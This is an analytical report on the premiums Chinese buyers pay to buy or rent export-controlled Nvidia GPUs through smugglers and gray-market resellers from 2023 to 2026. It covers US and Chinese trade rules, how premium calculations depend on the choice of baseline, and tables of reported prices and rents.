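# Price Premiums for Smuggled and Gray-Market Nvidia GPUs in China

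## The export controls, the resale market and how a premium is calculated

Nvidia, an American company, designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) that most AI developers use to train and run their models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China. Chinese buyers obtain many of them anyway, through smugglers and resellers, and usually pay more than an American buyer would for the same hardware. The price premium is the price in China divided by the price elsewhere, minus one, expressed as a percentage. A server that costs twice as much in China as in the United States has a premium of 100%. If it costs less in China, the premium is negative.

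Journalists and analysts collect these prices because they are evidence of whether the controls work. A control is binding if it leaves buyers with less computing power than they would otherwise have or makes them pay more for it. A binding control should push Chinese prices up, while one that stopped nobody should leave them close to American prices.

### The chips

Six data-center chips appear repeatedly in the price reports. The A100 dates from Nvidia's Ampere generation of 2020. The H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, which began in 2022, and the B200 and B300 to Blackwell, which began in 2024. The H20 is a weakened Hopper chip that Nvidia made for export to China. Sellers usually deal in eight-GPU servers, which also contain processors, memory and networking.

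US rules rank chips by total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula as

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

where MAC_TOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (the basic operation of AI arithmetic) per second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in each number. An H200 manages about 990 trillion such steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. On this scale the B300 scores 3.54 times as high as the H200 and 23.6 times as high as the H20.

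As of November 2026, the United States still bars exports of Blackwell and the newer Rubin chips to China but allows some H200 sales, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) explains that buyers want even the older H200 because it works with Nvidia's software and has some capabilities that Chinese chips have yet to match. Raw speed is probably the smaller part of the attraction, since Del Sozzo and colleagues rate the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C. But they estimate that Chinese firms such as Huawei had about 5% of Nvidia's production capacity in 2025, so buyers willing to accept Chinese chips may not find enough of them.

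### The rules that move prices

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. China has added import restrictions of its own. The main dates are these:

- October 2022: BIS restricted exports to China of chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or faster. The rule caught the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, nearly identical chips with slower connections.
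- October 2023: BIS tightened the thresholds, and the A800 and H800 fell under the ban too.
- April 2025: BIS began to require a license for the H20. China had by then imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, by the count in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by a research organization.
- July 2025: Washington lifted the H20 restriction, and China then restricted H20 imports itself.
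- December 2025: President Trump approved H200 sales to selected customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. On 13 January 2026 BIS said that it could review license applications for the H200 and comparable chips one by one.
- January 2026: Chinese customs officers began to hold H200s at the border.
- 16 November 2026: BIS filed a rule on remote access, aimed at Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips in other countries.

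The H200 therefore needs both US permission for export and Chinese permission for import, and as EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) points out, getting the first does not guarantee the second. Few chips had both in 2026. In July the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler described the number that had reached mainland China and Hong Kong as a "very small quantity", according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, had each received about 10,000 by August, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Each company's US license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of them had to stay outside the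 mainland. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. An H200 premium from 2026 therefore substantially reflects Chinese government restrictions as well as US controls. Blackwell prices are better evidence of the effect of US controls in this respect, because Washington never approved Blackwell exports to China.

Before the November rule, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent time on one in a foreign data center, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. The BIS press release (2026) on the rule is dated 15 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million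 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. That threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires a license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, but it exempts qualifying US-headquartered buyers.

Both parts of the rule can raise prices in China, the first by sending would-be renters back to the domestic market and the second by reducing the supply available to smugglers. Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license, so prices from November and December 2026 may not show the rule's full effect.

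### How restricted chips come up for sale in China

In this report, a smuggled chip is one brought into China in breach of US export controls. The trade has two steps, which Epoch AI calls diversion and resale. A company outside China buys servers through ordinary channels, and intermediaries then redirect them to China, where brokers find a buyer. 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by the *South China Morning Post*, also describes brokers who buy lawfully in other regions and reroute the goods. The largest known case is a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that they sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a pass-through company, which sent most of them on to China. The final buyer's price has to cover each intermediary's margin and compensation for risk.

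Shipping the chips to China breaks US law, but Epoch AI notes that selling them there is not illegal under Chinese law, which is why this open or half-open resale is called a gray market. Reporters for the hardware-review outlet Gamers Nexus traveled through Hong Kong, Shenzhen and other cities for *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) and concluded that inside China the trade is "just a market". In *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, Ferreira (2026) likewise described finding a restricted chip in Shenzhen as a matter of asking the right person.

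People outside the trade know the prices because sellers who need customers advertise and take reporters' calls. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores a month later.

Because China's customs has held H200 shipments, a reseller's H200 may also have entered the country against Chinese rules. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* described such purchases as newly risky. Published prices come disproportionately from brokers who take calls from strangers, since some large users arrange their own imports and never deal with a public seller. The brokers' customers may be paying more than big companies do in private deals, but it is hard to know without prices from those deals.

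### The formula and a worked example

Most gray-market sellers quote in yuan, so the calculation has two steps:

Price in China in dollars = price in yuan ÷ yuan per dollar

Premium = (price in China ÷ baseline price) − 1

The baseline is the price outside China, usually a US price for the same server. In an invented example, a seller in Shenzhen quotes 7,000,000 yuan for an eight-GPU server, which is $1,000,000 at 7 yuan to the dollar. If the same server costs $400,000 in the United States, the premium is 1,000,000 ÷ 400,000 − 1 = 1.5, or 150%.

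Headlines often give a multiple of the US price instead of a percentage premium, and the two are easy to confuse. A price five times the US price is a premium of 400%. The word "tripled" can also mislead, because it usually compares Chinese prices at two dates. For example, AsiaOne reports that an H200 server cost about three times as much in October 2026 as a year earlier. This is a price rise within China, and calculating a premium would also require a US price.

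The table below keeps the invented quote and changes one thing at a time. All of its prices are invented too.

| What changes | Price in China | Baseline price | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (US list price as baseline) | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | 150% |
| Baseline is Nvidia's price to the server maker | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | 233% |
| Baseline is the US resale price | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | 100% |
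| A dollar buys 7.3 yuan | $959,000 | $400,000 | 140% |
| The quote includes 13% value-added tax, now removed | $885,000 | $400,000 | 121% |
| The US price includes $40,000 of support, now removed | $1,000,000 | $360,000 | 178% |
| The server is used, and so is the US one | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | 300% |
| The quote covers eight loose cards | $1,000,000 | $320,000 | 213% |
| The buyer bargains the seller down by 20% | $800,000 | $400,000 | 100% |

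### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline price distorts premium estimates the most, partly because no official figure exists. Nvidia typically announces no retail price for its top data-center chips, and large customers negotiate their own deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of the GPUs from their per-dollar analysis because they lacked reliable prices. Epoch AI values smuggled servers at the original equipment manufacturer's price and suggests that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times as high, a premium of 50% to 100%. The premium on the same sales would be smaller if measured against US resale prices when American buyers were also paying more than the manufacturer's price. The best baseline for judging the controls is probably what a US buyer would pay today for the same server with the same delivery time, because using a list price that no one can buy at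 would attribute the effect of a worldwide shortage to export policy.

Some reports measure the premium against a price in China. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a 50% premium on H200 servers, based on a black-market price of about $330,000 and Nvidia's list price for China. That list price must have been about $220,000. If a US buyer had to pay $300,000 for such a server, the premium as defined here would have been 10%.

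Baseline prices also become outdated. In June 2026, 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026) put the US price of a B300 server at about $400,000. Ferreira's headline in late November put Chinese prices at up to $3.4 million, or "5x to 6x" the American level, which implies a US price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000 if the multiple applies to the top of the range. Dividing the November price by the June baseline would give a multiple of 8.5.

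### Tax, currency and what the buyer receives

Currency conversion is a smaller problem, though rounded figures in the press make it worse. 快科技's report converts 8 million yuan to about $1.1 million, or about 7.3 yuan to the dollar, and the table applies that rate to the invented quote. Conversions should use the rate on the day of the quote. China's value-added tax, at a standard rate of 13%, matters more because a Chinese seller may quote with or without it, while US list prices exclude sales tax.

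Nvidia has said it will not provide service or support for B300 systems diverted to restricted countries, 快科技 reported. A buyer in China therefore pays more than a buyer elsewhere but gets no warranty, so a premium calculated from the two prices alone is too low.

Ignoring a GPU's condition can make the premium look too high or too low. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) describes five-year-old A100 servers, which should be compared with used A100 servers in the United States, not with the launch price. The repair shops that Gamers Nexus visited salvage parts from dead boards and rebuild cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions, and these cards may have no US equivalent.

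Prices per card are also hard to compare with prices per server. In October 2026, a Chinese university's tender result listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, EconoTimes reported. Eight would cost about 3.5 million yuan at that price, but sellers were asking more than 6 million for an eight-GPU H200 server that month. The server's other hardware explains part of the gap. The cards were also PCIe models, which fit a standard slot, whereas many eight-GPU servers use a different module with faster links between the chips.

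### Asking prices and transaction prices

Another difference between the two H200 figures is that the first came from a tender and the second was an asking price, meaning what a seller quotes. Outsiders seldom see the transaction price, which is what a buyer pays. EconoTimes cautioned that a quote for the server does not confirm that anyone bought one. A tender result is closer to a transaction, although this one did not confirm delivery either.

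Asking prices tend to be higher than what buyers pay, because sellers leave room to bargain and a buyer who takes several hundred chips can expect a better rate than a reporter asking about one server. A broker can also quote for goods he has yet to find. In a shortage, a quote may not reflect any actual sale. 方's report of early December 2026 gives a $3 million quote for a B300 server, while a reseller in Shenzhen said the model had already sold out and buyers were having to settle for the H200, H100 or A100.

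These errors compound. Suppose the seller in the invented example accepts 20% less than he asked, his price includes value-added tax, and the fair comparison is a US resale price of $500,000. The price in China then falls to about $708,000, and the premium calculated from the same quote falls from 150% to 42%.

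## Reported purchase prices in China, 2023 to 2026

The first published prices for restricted Nvidia chips in China came from Huaqiangbei, the electronics district of Shenzhen, in 2023. For *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips*, Ye, Kirton and Lin (2023) met two vendors there who offered small numbers of A100 cards at $20,000 each, double the usual price. In *Tech war*, a *South China Morning Post* report from the same year, Pan and Deng quoted a vendor in the district asking 128,000 yuan ($17,709), 77% above Nvidia's suggested price of about $10,000. These were asking prices for loose cards. Pan and Deng found it hard to verify whether the many sellers advertising on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had the chips.

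### Three large orders in 2024

By 2024, news reports described orders for hundreds of servers at a time. The Information, a technology news site, reported that an electric appliance company in eastern China ordered 300 eight-GPU H100 servers for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia had the company set up a Malaysian shell company to hide the connection. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, according to a passage that Epoch AI quotes.

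*With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans* (Swanson and Fu, *New York Times*, August 2024) describes a business owner who had shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed the reporters photos and a message in which he and his supplier arranged the April delivery for $103 million. Epoch AI lists another order, of about 4,800 chips for $230 million, under the name of a broker called Mike.

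The price per chip is almost the same in all three:

$120 million ÷ 2,400 = $50,000

$230 million ÷ 4,800 ≈ $47,900

$103 million ÷ 2,000 = $51,500

Each figure includes the chip's share of the server's cost. The last figure is an upper limit, because the shipment held more than 2,000 chips. It also seems to be what the business owner paid his supplier, in which case his customers probably paid more.

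Epoch AI's table nevertheless implies very different premiums for two of these orders, 106% for the 2,000-chip order and 28% for the 4,800-chip order. The buyers paid similar prices per chip, so the gap comes from the manufacturer's prices used as baselines, which are about $50 million ($25,000 a chip) for the first order and $180 million ($37,500 a chip) for the second.

Epoch AI gives no source for either baseline. Two other H100 cases in the same table work out to exactly $25,000 a chip, so that figure is probably a standard assumption. Eight chips at $37,500 come to $300,000, which looks like the price of a complete server.

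Court documents support this reading. According to The Wire China, a business magazine, an accused smuggler paid Lenovo a deposit in January 2025 on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s in total. A baseboard holds eight GPUs but lacks a server's CPUs, memory and casing. The baseboards cost about $185,000 each, or $23,200 per GPU. A baseline of $25,000 per GPU is therefore close to the price of the GPUs alone, so it overstates the premium on a whole server. With a baseline of $300,000 per server, the premiums on the three orders are 28% to 37%.

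The spot price of an H100 server in China seems to have fallen during 2024. TweakTown, citing a July *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reported that some distributors offered eight-GPU servers for $300,000, about a quarter less than the $412,000 that eight chips cost in the April shipment. However, the distributors sold both A100s and H100s, so the $300,000 offer may have been for the older A100.

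### Contracts and invoices in 2025

The best-documented premium comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported in July 2025 that an eight-GPU B200 system sold in China for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000), about 50% more than in the United States. This implies a US price of roughly $280,000 to $330,000. The newspaper used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the deals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. One distributor, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of the systems. At these prices, that would be 800 to 950 systems, consistent with the newspaper's count of several hundred.

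Digitimes' *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* reports that vendors advertised testing and after-sales support along with the hardware. Buyers could not get these services from Nvidia, so some of the premium may have paid for them.

Tax invoices from May and June 2025 show a lower price for the older Hopper generation. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, invoiced a Shenzhen subsidiary for 308 servers for a total of $92 million, or about $299,000 each. Of these, 276 were Supermicro machines built for the H100 or H200, and the other 32 were a Dell model that can hold several kinds of chip. An invoice is better evidence than a quote, but a sale within a corporate group may not be at the market price. Sharetronic also had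 a reason to prefer high values, because it submitted the invoices to a credit agency when it offered servers as collateral for loans. The company says its assets came from legal channels, and Dell says it has no record of the alleged sales.

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, worth $1.7 million in total, or about $30,000 each on average (C4ADS, 2026). The chips were part of much larger contracts, so their assigned values may differ from what they would have cost separately.

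Legal chips could be cheaper in China than in the United States. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites reports that Chinese buyers were offered export-approved H200s at $27,000 each when US online prices were about $30,000 to $34,000, which would be a discount of 10% to 21%. IFP cautions that large US customers negotiate privately and some may pay less than $27,000. Because of customs holds, few Chinese buyers got the offered price.

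### The rise in 2026

The B300 server has the most complete price record in 2026. On 30 April, Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters, citing four anonymous industry sources, that it cost about 7 million yuan in China, up from about 4 million in late 2025. Two of the sources put the US price at about $550,000, up from around $500,000. At the article's exchange rate of 6.83 yuan to the dollar, the premium rose from about 17% to 86% in roughly four months.

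In June the *Financial Times* interviewed several Chinese chip traders and found a price of more than 8 million yuan for the DGX B300, Nvidia's own-brand version. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market* repeats the newspaper's US price of about $400,000. The premium is at least 190% over that price, but about 113% over the $550,000 that Reuters had reported in April. The Chinese price had risen by only about 14% since April, so most of the apparent jump in the premium comes from the lower baseline. Reuters' baseline is probably the better one, because Reuters gave a date and a recent trend for it.

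Prices for older and smaller hardware rose at least as fast. James, relaying the same *Financial Times* report, puts the price of an A100 server at 200,000 yuan in late 2025 and as much as 600,000 by June 2026. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card popular with start-ups, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000.

The A100 was still much cheaper than in 2023, when the Huaqiangbei vendor wanted 128,000 yuan for a card alone. If the 2026 servers held the usual eight GPUs, 600,000 yuan works out to 75,000 yuan per chip, including the server. However, the A100 belonged to the most widely used generation in 2023, and the servers priced in 2026 were up to five or six years old.

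These prices are best compared in yuan because outlets' dollar conversions differ so much. James's article converts 600,000 yuan to $82,000 in one place and $67,000 in another. At Reuters' April rate, it would be $88,000.

By early December, the B300 server cost about 22 million yuan ($3 million), according to the *South China Morning Post* report that 方 summarizes. That was more than five times the price a year earlier.

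### One price, several multiples

The *Washington Post* had found similar prices in Shenzhen in late November, where vendors quoted $3 million to $3.4 million for a B300 server. The newspaper gave a US price of $500,000 to $600,000, and the "5x to 6x" in Ferreira's headline comes from that comparison. The *South China Morning Post* compared its own $3 million figure with a US price of $770,000 to $1.2 million.

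The same $3 million server carries a 500% premium if the US baseline price is $500,000, and a 150% premium if it is $1.2 million.

The lower baseline continues the trend in Reuters' figures, which rose from $500,000 in late 2025 to $550,000 in April. The higher one would mean that US prices had risen by at least 40% since April and perhaps more than doubled. That is possible for a buyer who wants a server immediately, because Nvidia's then interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in mid-November that demand far exceeded supply. The two newspapers may have priced different purchases, one close to list price with a long wait and the other on the spot market. If the higher baseline is a spot price, it could be the fairer comparison, because a Shenzhen vendor with a server in stock also offers immediate delivery. The premium was still at least 150% on any of these baselines, well above April's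 86%.

The table below lists the reported prices in order. The premiums in the B300 rows from late 2025 to June 2026 use Reuters' April exchange rate. A dash means the source gives no comparable US price.

| Date | Chip | Unit | Price in China | Baseline price | Premium | Source and how it was obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A100 | Card | $20,000 | $10,000 | 100% | Ye and colleagues: two anonymous vendors, in person |
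| 2023 | A100 | Card | 128,000 yuan ($17,709) | $10,000 | 77% | Pan and Deng: one vendor's quote |
| April 2024 | Nvidia's "most advanced" | Eight chips with server | $412,000 at most | $300,000 (inferred) | 37% | Swanson and Fu: photos and a supplier's message |
| 2024 | H100 | Eight-GPU server | $400,000 | $300,000 (inferred) | 33% | The Information: report on a broker's order |
| 2024 | Counted as H100 | Eight chips with server | $383,000 | $300,000 | 28% | Epoch AI: press report of a broker's order |
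| July 2024 | A100 or H100 | Eight-GPU server | $300,000 | – | – | TweakTown, from the *Wall Street Journal*: distributors' offers |
| May–June 2025 | Mostly H100 or H200 | Server | $299,000 | – | – | Tom's Hardware, from Bloomberg: invoices to a subsidiary |
| July 2025 | B200 | Eight-GPU server | 3–3.5 million yuan | $280,000–$330,000 (implied) | 50% | Tom's Hardware, from the *Financial Times*: contracts, filings, participants |
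| July 2025–Jan. 2026 | Various | Chip | $30,000 | – | – | C4ADS: purchases within larger contracts |
| Late 2025 | B300 | Eight-GPU server | 4 million yuan | $500,000 | 17% | Pan and colleagues: anonymous industry sources |
| Around January 2026 | H200 | Eight-GPU server | $330,000 | $220,000 (list price for China) | 50% | Tom's Hardware: relayed black-market price |
| April 2026 | B300 | Eight-GPU server | 7 million yuan | $550,000 | 86% | Pan and colleagues: anonymous industry sources |
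| June 2026 | B300 | Eight-GPU server | Over 8 million yuan | $400,000, or $550,000 in April | Over 190%, or over 110% | OODA Loop, from the *Financial Times*: several traders |
| June 2026 | A100 | Server | Up to 600,000 yuan | – | – | James, from the *Financial Times*: traders |
| June 2026 | RTX 6000 Pro | Card | Up to 130,000 yuan | – | – | James, from the *Financial Times*: traders |
| October 2026 | H200 | Eight-GPU server | Over 6 million yuan | – | – | EconoTimes: asking price |
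| Late November 2026 | B300 | Eight-GPU server | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–$600,000 | 400–580% | *Washington Post*: vendors' quotes in Shenzhen |
| Early December 2026 | B300 | Eight-GPU server | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000–$1.2 million | 150–290% | 方, from the *South China Morning Post*: black-market quote |

### Why prices rose in 2026

Traders and industry sources cite US enforcement first among the causes of the scarcity. Reuters' sources dated the scarcity from March 2026, when US authorities charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, over the alleged diversion of servers to China. James writes that Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations, and that traders' re-export routes dried up.

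Chinese customs blocked approved H200s, so buyers who might have settled for this legal alternative could not get it. Reuters' sources said that uncertainty over the H200 also pushed up the price of the B300.

Nvidia has also pressured its partners. It told Reuters that they had to commit to strict compliance. In November it reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Southeast Asia was the main transit route for B200s in 2025.

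Demand rose over the same months. Morgan Stanley reported that the AI developers MiniMax and Zhipu, along with Alibaba's Qwen models, processed up to six or seven times as many tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes) in February and March 2026 as in December. Chinese manufacturers could not yet supply enough chips for this work. Huawei's new Ascend 950PR was still in limited production in June.

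The rise is hard to divide among these causes because they all arrived within a few months of each other. Worldwide costs, such as the higher price of memory chips, should raise US prices too. Between late 2025 and April 2026, the price of a B300 server rose by about $50,000 in the United States and about $440,000 in China, so global costs probably explain only about a ninth of the Chinese increase.

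The A100's price is a sign of how far the shortage had spread. Few new A100s can have entered China in 2026, so the crackdown probably did little to reduce the supply there. The price tripled mainly because buyers who could not get newer chips, or could no longer afford them, bid for A100s instead.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 may have widened the premium by raising prices in China and lowering them elsewhere. It sent Chinese renters back to the domestic market, and three people told CNBC that sellers outside China began to offer thousands of B300s that had been meant for data centers serving Chinese customers. Jack Duhamel, president of the hardware marketplace GPU Mart, said the surge in supply came directly from the rule. But the published quotes are too far apart in time to show how much of the increase from 8 million yuan in June to 22 million in December came after the rule,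 and H200 servers had already passed 6 million yuan in October.

### How far to trust the quotes

The highest prices have the weakest evidence. The *Washington Post* could not authenticate the servers its reporter heard about, and sellers wanted a deposit before they would allow a viewing, which could be a sensible precaution in an illicit supply chain or a sign of fraud. One Shenzhen vendor told the newspaper that Russians and Iranians also bought Nvidia chips from him. If so, Chinese demand is not the only demand affecting the Shenzhen price.

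Prices from anonymous sources are more credible when several sources agree. The two A100 prices reported in 2023 are within about 13% of each other, and the prices of the three 2024 orders are within 8%. Reuters and the *Financial Times* independently gave 4 million yuan as the B300's starting price in late 2025. Agreement is weaker evidence when sellers have read the same coverage. That is more likely for the $3 million quotes of late 2026, because the trade was international news at the time.

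Even the reports of large orders rely partly on what brokers told reporters. Epoch AI allows for this in its estimate of smuggling volume by assuming that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate, with a 90% range of 61% to 94%.

The 50% premium of July 2025 is the best-supported figure in the series because contracts back the B200 price. The 86% premium of April 2026 is reasonably reliable, since it is based on four sources and a US price from the same month. A premium of several hundred percent in late 2026 is plausible given the shortage, but no published contract or invoice yet confirms that a buyer paid 22 million yuan for a B300 server.

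## Rental rates for Nvidia servers in China

Many Chinese users of Nvidia servers rent them. Purchase prices reflect the current cost of bringing another server into China, while rental rates are what users pay for servers already there. That stock changes slowly because, as GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* points out, the US Commerce Department can't remove chips that have already got through. A crackdown on smuggling can therefore raise purchase prices within weeks while rents barely change.

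Chinese data centers often quote a monthly charge in yuan for a whole eight-GPU server. A month averages 730 hours, so the conversion is:

Dollars per GPU-hour = monthly rent in yuan ÷ yuan per dollar ÷ (8 × 730)

The 2026 conversions below use about 6.77 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

### Cheap A100s in 2024

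The main comparison of Chinese and American rental rates comes from a September 2024 *Financial Times* article by Ryan McMorrow and Eleanor Olcott, reposted by Low (2024) as *Nvidia's AI Chips Are Cheaper In China Than the US*. Four small Chinese cloud providers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, while similar services in the United States cost about $10. The price per GPU-hour was therefore about $0.75 in China and $1.25 in the United States, or about 40% lower in China.

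Large cloud providers charged much more than small ones in both countries. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China* reports that Alibaba and ByteDance charged two to four times as much as the small Chinese firms, and that discounts made their rates similar to the $15 to $32 an hour at Amazon Web Services. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because two to four times the small firms' $6 is $12 to $24, a lower range than Amazon's even before any discount. But they suggest that the gap between the two countries was smaller at the large providers than at the small ones.

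The newspaper took the low rents as a sign that China had plenty of Nvidia chips and that smugglers were getting around the controls. One of its sources, quoted in TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024), said large companies were at a disadvantage because they had to consider compliance and were reluctant to use smuggled chips. The purchase price of an eight-GPU H100 server also fell, from as much as 3.2 million yuan after the US tightened its rules in October 2023 to about 2.5 million by September 2024.

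Low rents show that supply was ample relative to demand at the time, but not how many chips China had, because weak demand would also have lowered rents.

### The H100 glut of 2024 and 2025

Demand was weaker than investors had expected. At the height of the boom, from late 2023 to early 2024, companies and local governments announced more than 500 data center projects across China, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*. A state program to build computing hubs in the western provinces drew speculators. Many companies that had registered language models then stopped training them. Of the 144 that registered models in 2024, only about 10% were still investing heavily in training, and many of the others adapted existing models, typically DeepSeek's.

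*MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that new data centers were standing idle. By then, the monthly rent for an eight-GPU H100 server had fallen to 75,000 yuan from a peak of about 180,000, according to TechSpot. At the article's exchange rates, that was a drop from $4.30 to $1.77 per GPU-hour. Some operators left their facilities idle because renting them out would have lost money.

*The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, puts one-year H100 contracts at a low of $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025. The index's recorded rise begins then, seven months after the Chinese figure, so it is only a rough guide to rents in March 2025. If October was the low point of the year, renters outside China paid at least $1.70 in March too, and the Chinese premium was at most 4%.

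### Shortage in 2026

By spring 2026, the glut had turned into a shortage. Gasgoo's *Not Hype, the Compute Shortage Is Real* (2026) cites official figures showing that China used more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March, over 40% more than at the end of 2025. The brokerage Dongwu Securities found that only the top cloud providers could get a reasonably adequate supply of high-end computing power.

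H100 rents nevertheless stayed moderate. In July, suppliers mostly asked 75,000 to 80,000 yuan a month for a server, or $1.90 to $2.02 per GPU-hour, according to *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity* (2026) by Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a price-reporting company that began tracking computing rents that month. A regional operator bid 65,000 to 68,000 yuan, but suppliers were generally unwilling to deal at that price. The asking rent was almost the same as in March 2025, although rents may have fallen further and recovered in between. Contract rents outside China had meanwhile risen to $2.35 by March 2026, so Chinese asking rents were about 14% to 19% lower than that baseline.

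The newer H200 was much more expensive. SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026) reports that the monthly rent for an H200 server passed 140,000 yuan in August, up from a usual range of 120,000 to 135,000. It also lists an H100 server in Zhejiang at 76,000 yuan on a one-year lease, so the H200 server cost 84% more to rent. At Nebius, a cloud provider outside China, an H200 cost only 17% more than an H100, according to the list prices in 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* ($4.50 against $3.85 per GPU-hour until the end of September). The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but more memory, and Chinese renters were evidently paying a great deal for the extra memory.

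SMM also publishes a composite index, which converts rents for several chips, including the A100, H20 and Huawei's Ascend 910B, into a price for the computing capacity of one H100. It stood at 16.535 yuan per GPU-hour ($2.44) on 20 November, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026). H100 rents outside China were higher in mid-October. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for transactions and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. The Chinese index is 11% below the transaction figure, and would be 21% below it without the value-added tax that the index includes. However, a composite can move differently from the rent of an actual H100.

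| Date | Chip | Rent in China per GPU-hour | Comparison rate | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 peak | H100 | $4.30 | – | – |
| September 2024 | A100, small clouds | $0.75 | $1.25 | −40% |
| March 2025 | H100 | $1.77 | At least $1.70 (inferred) | 4% at most |
| July 2026 | H100 | $1.90–$2.02 | $2.35 (one-year contracts, March) | −14% to −19% |
| August 2026 | H200 | $3.54 | $4.50 (Nebius list price) | −21% |
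| 20 November 2026 | H100-equivalent | $2.44 | $2.74 (H100 transactions, mid-October) | −11% |

The H200 row is the least reliable because Nebius's price is for on-demand rental, which usually costs more per hour than a monthly lease. The Chinese discount may therefore be smaller than 21% or may not exist.

### B300 rents after the remote-access rule

After the remote-access rule of November 2026, B300 rents rose in China and fell outside it. By early December, resellers in China reported that B300 servers were out of stock even for rent, and that rents had risen nearly 10% since mid-November.

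Outside China, the rent for a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 per GPU-hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) takes these figures from an index kept by Liquid Compute, a New York startup. The startup's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said Asian data centers that had served Tencent and other Chinese companies now had spare capacity and were trying to rent it to Americans. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and the related GB300 fell 10% in November, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026). If rents rose 10% in China and fell 7% to 10% elsewhere, the ratio of Chinese rents to rents elsewhere rose by about 18% to 22% in a few weeks.

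The rule probably caused much of the fall in B300 rents outside China. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows that rents for the B200, H100 and H200 rose in the week to 28 November while the B300's fell. A general drop in demand should have lowered all four rents, but the surge of B300s for sale that Stan reported after the rule would lower the B300's in particular.

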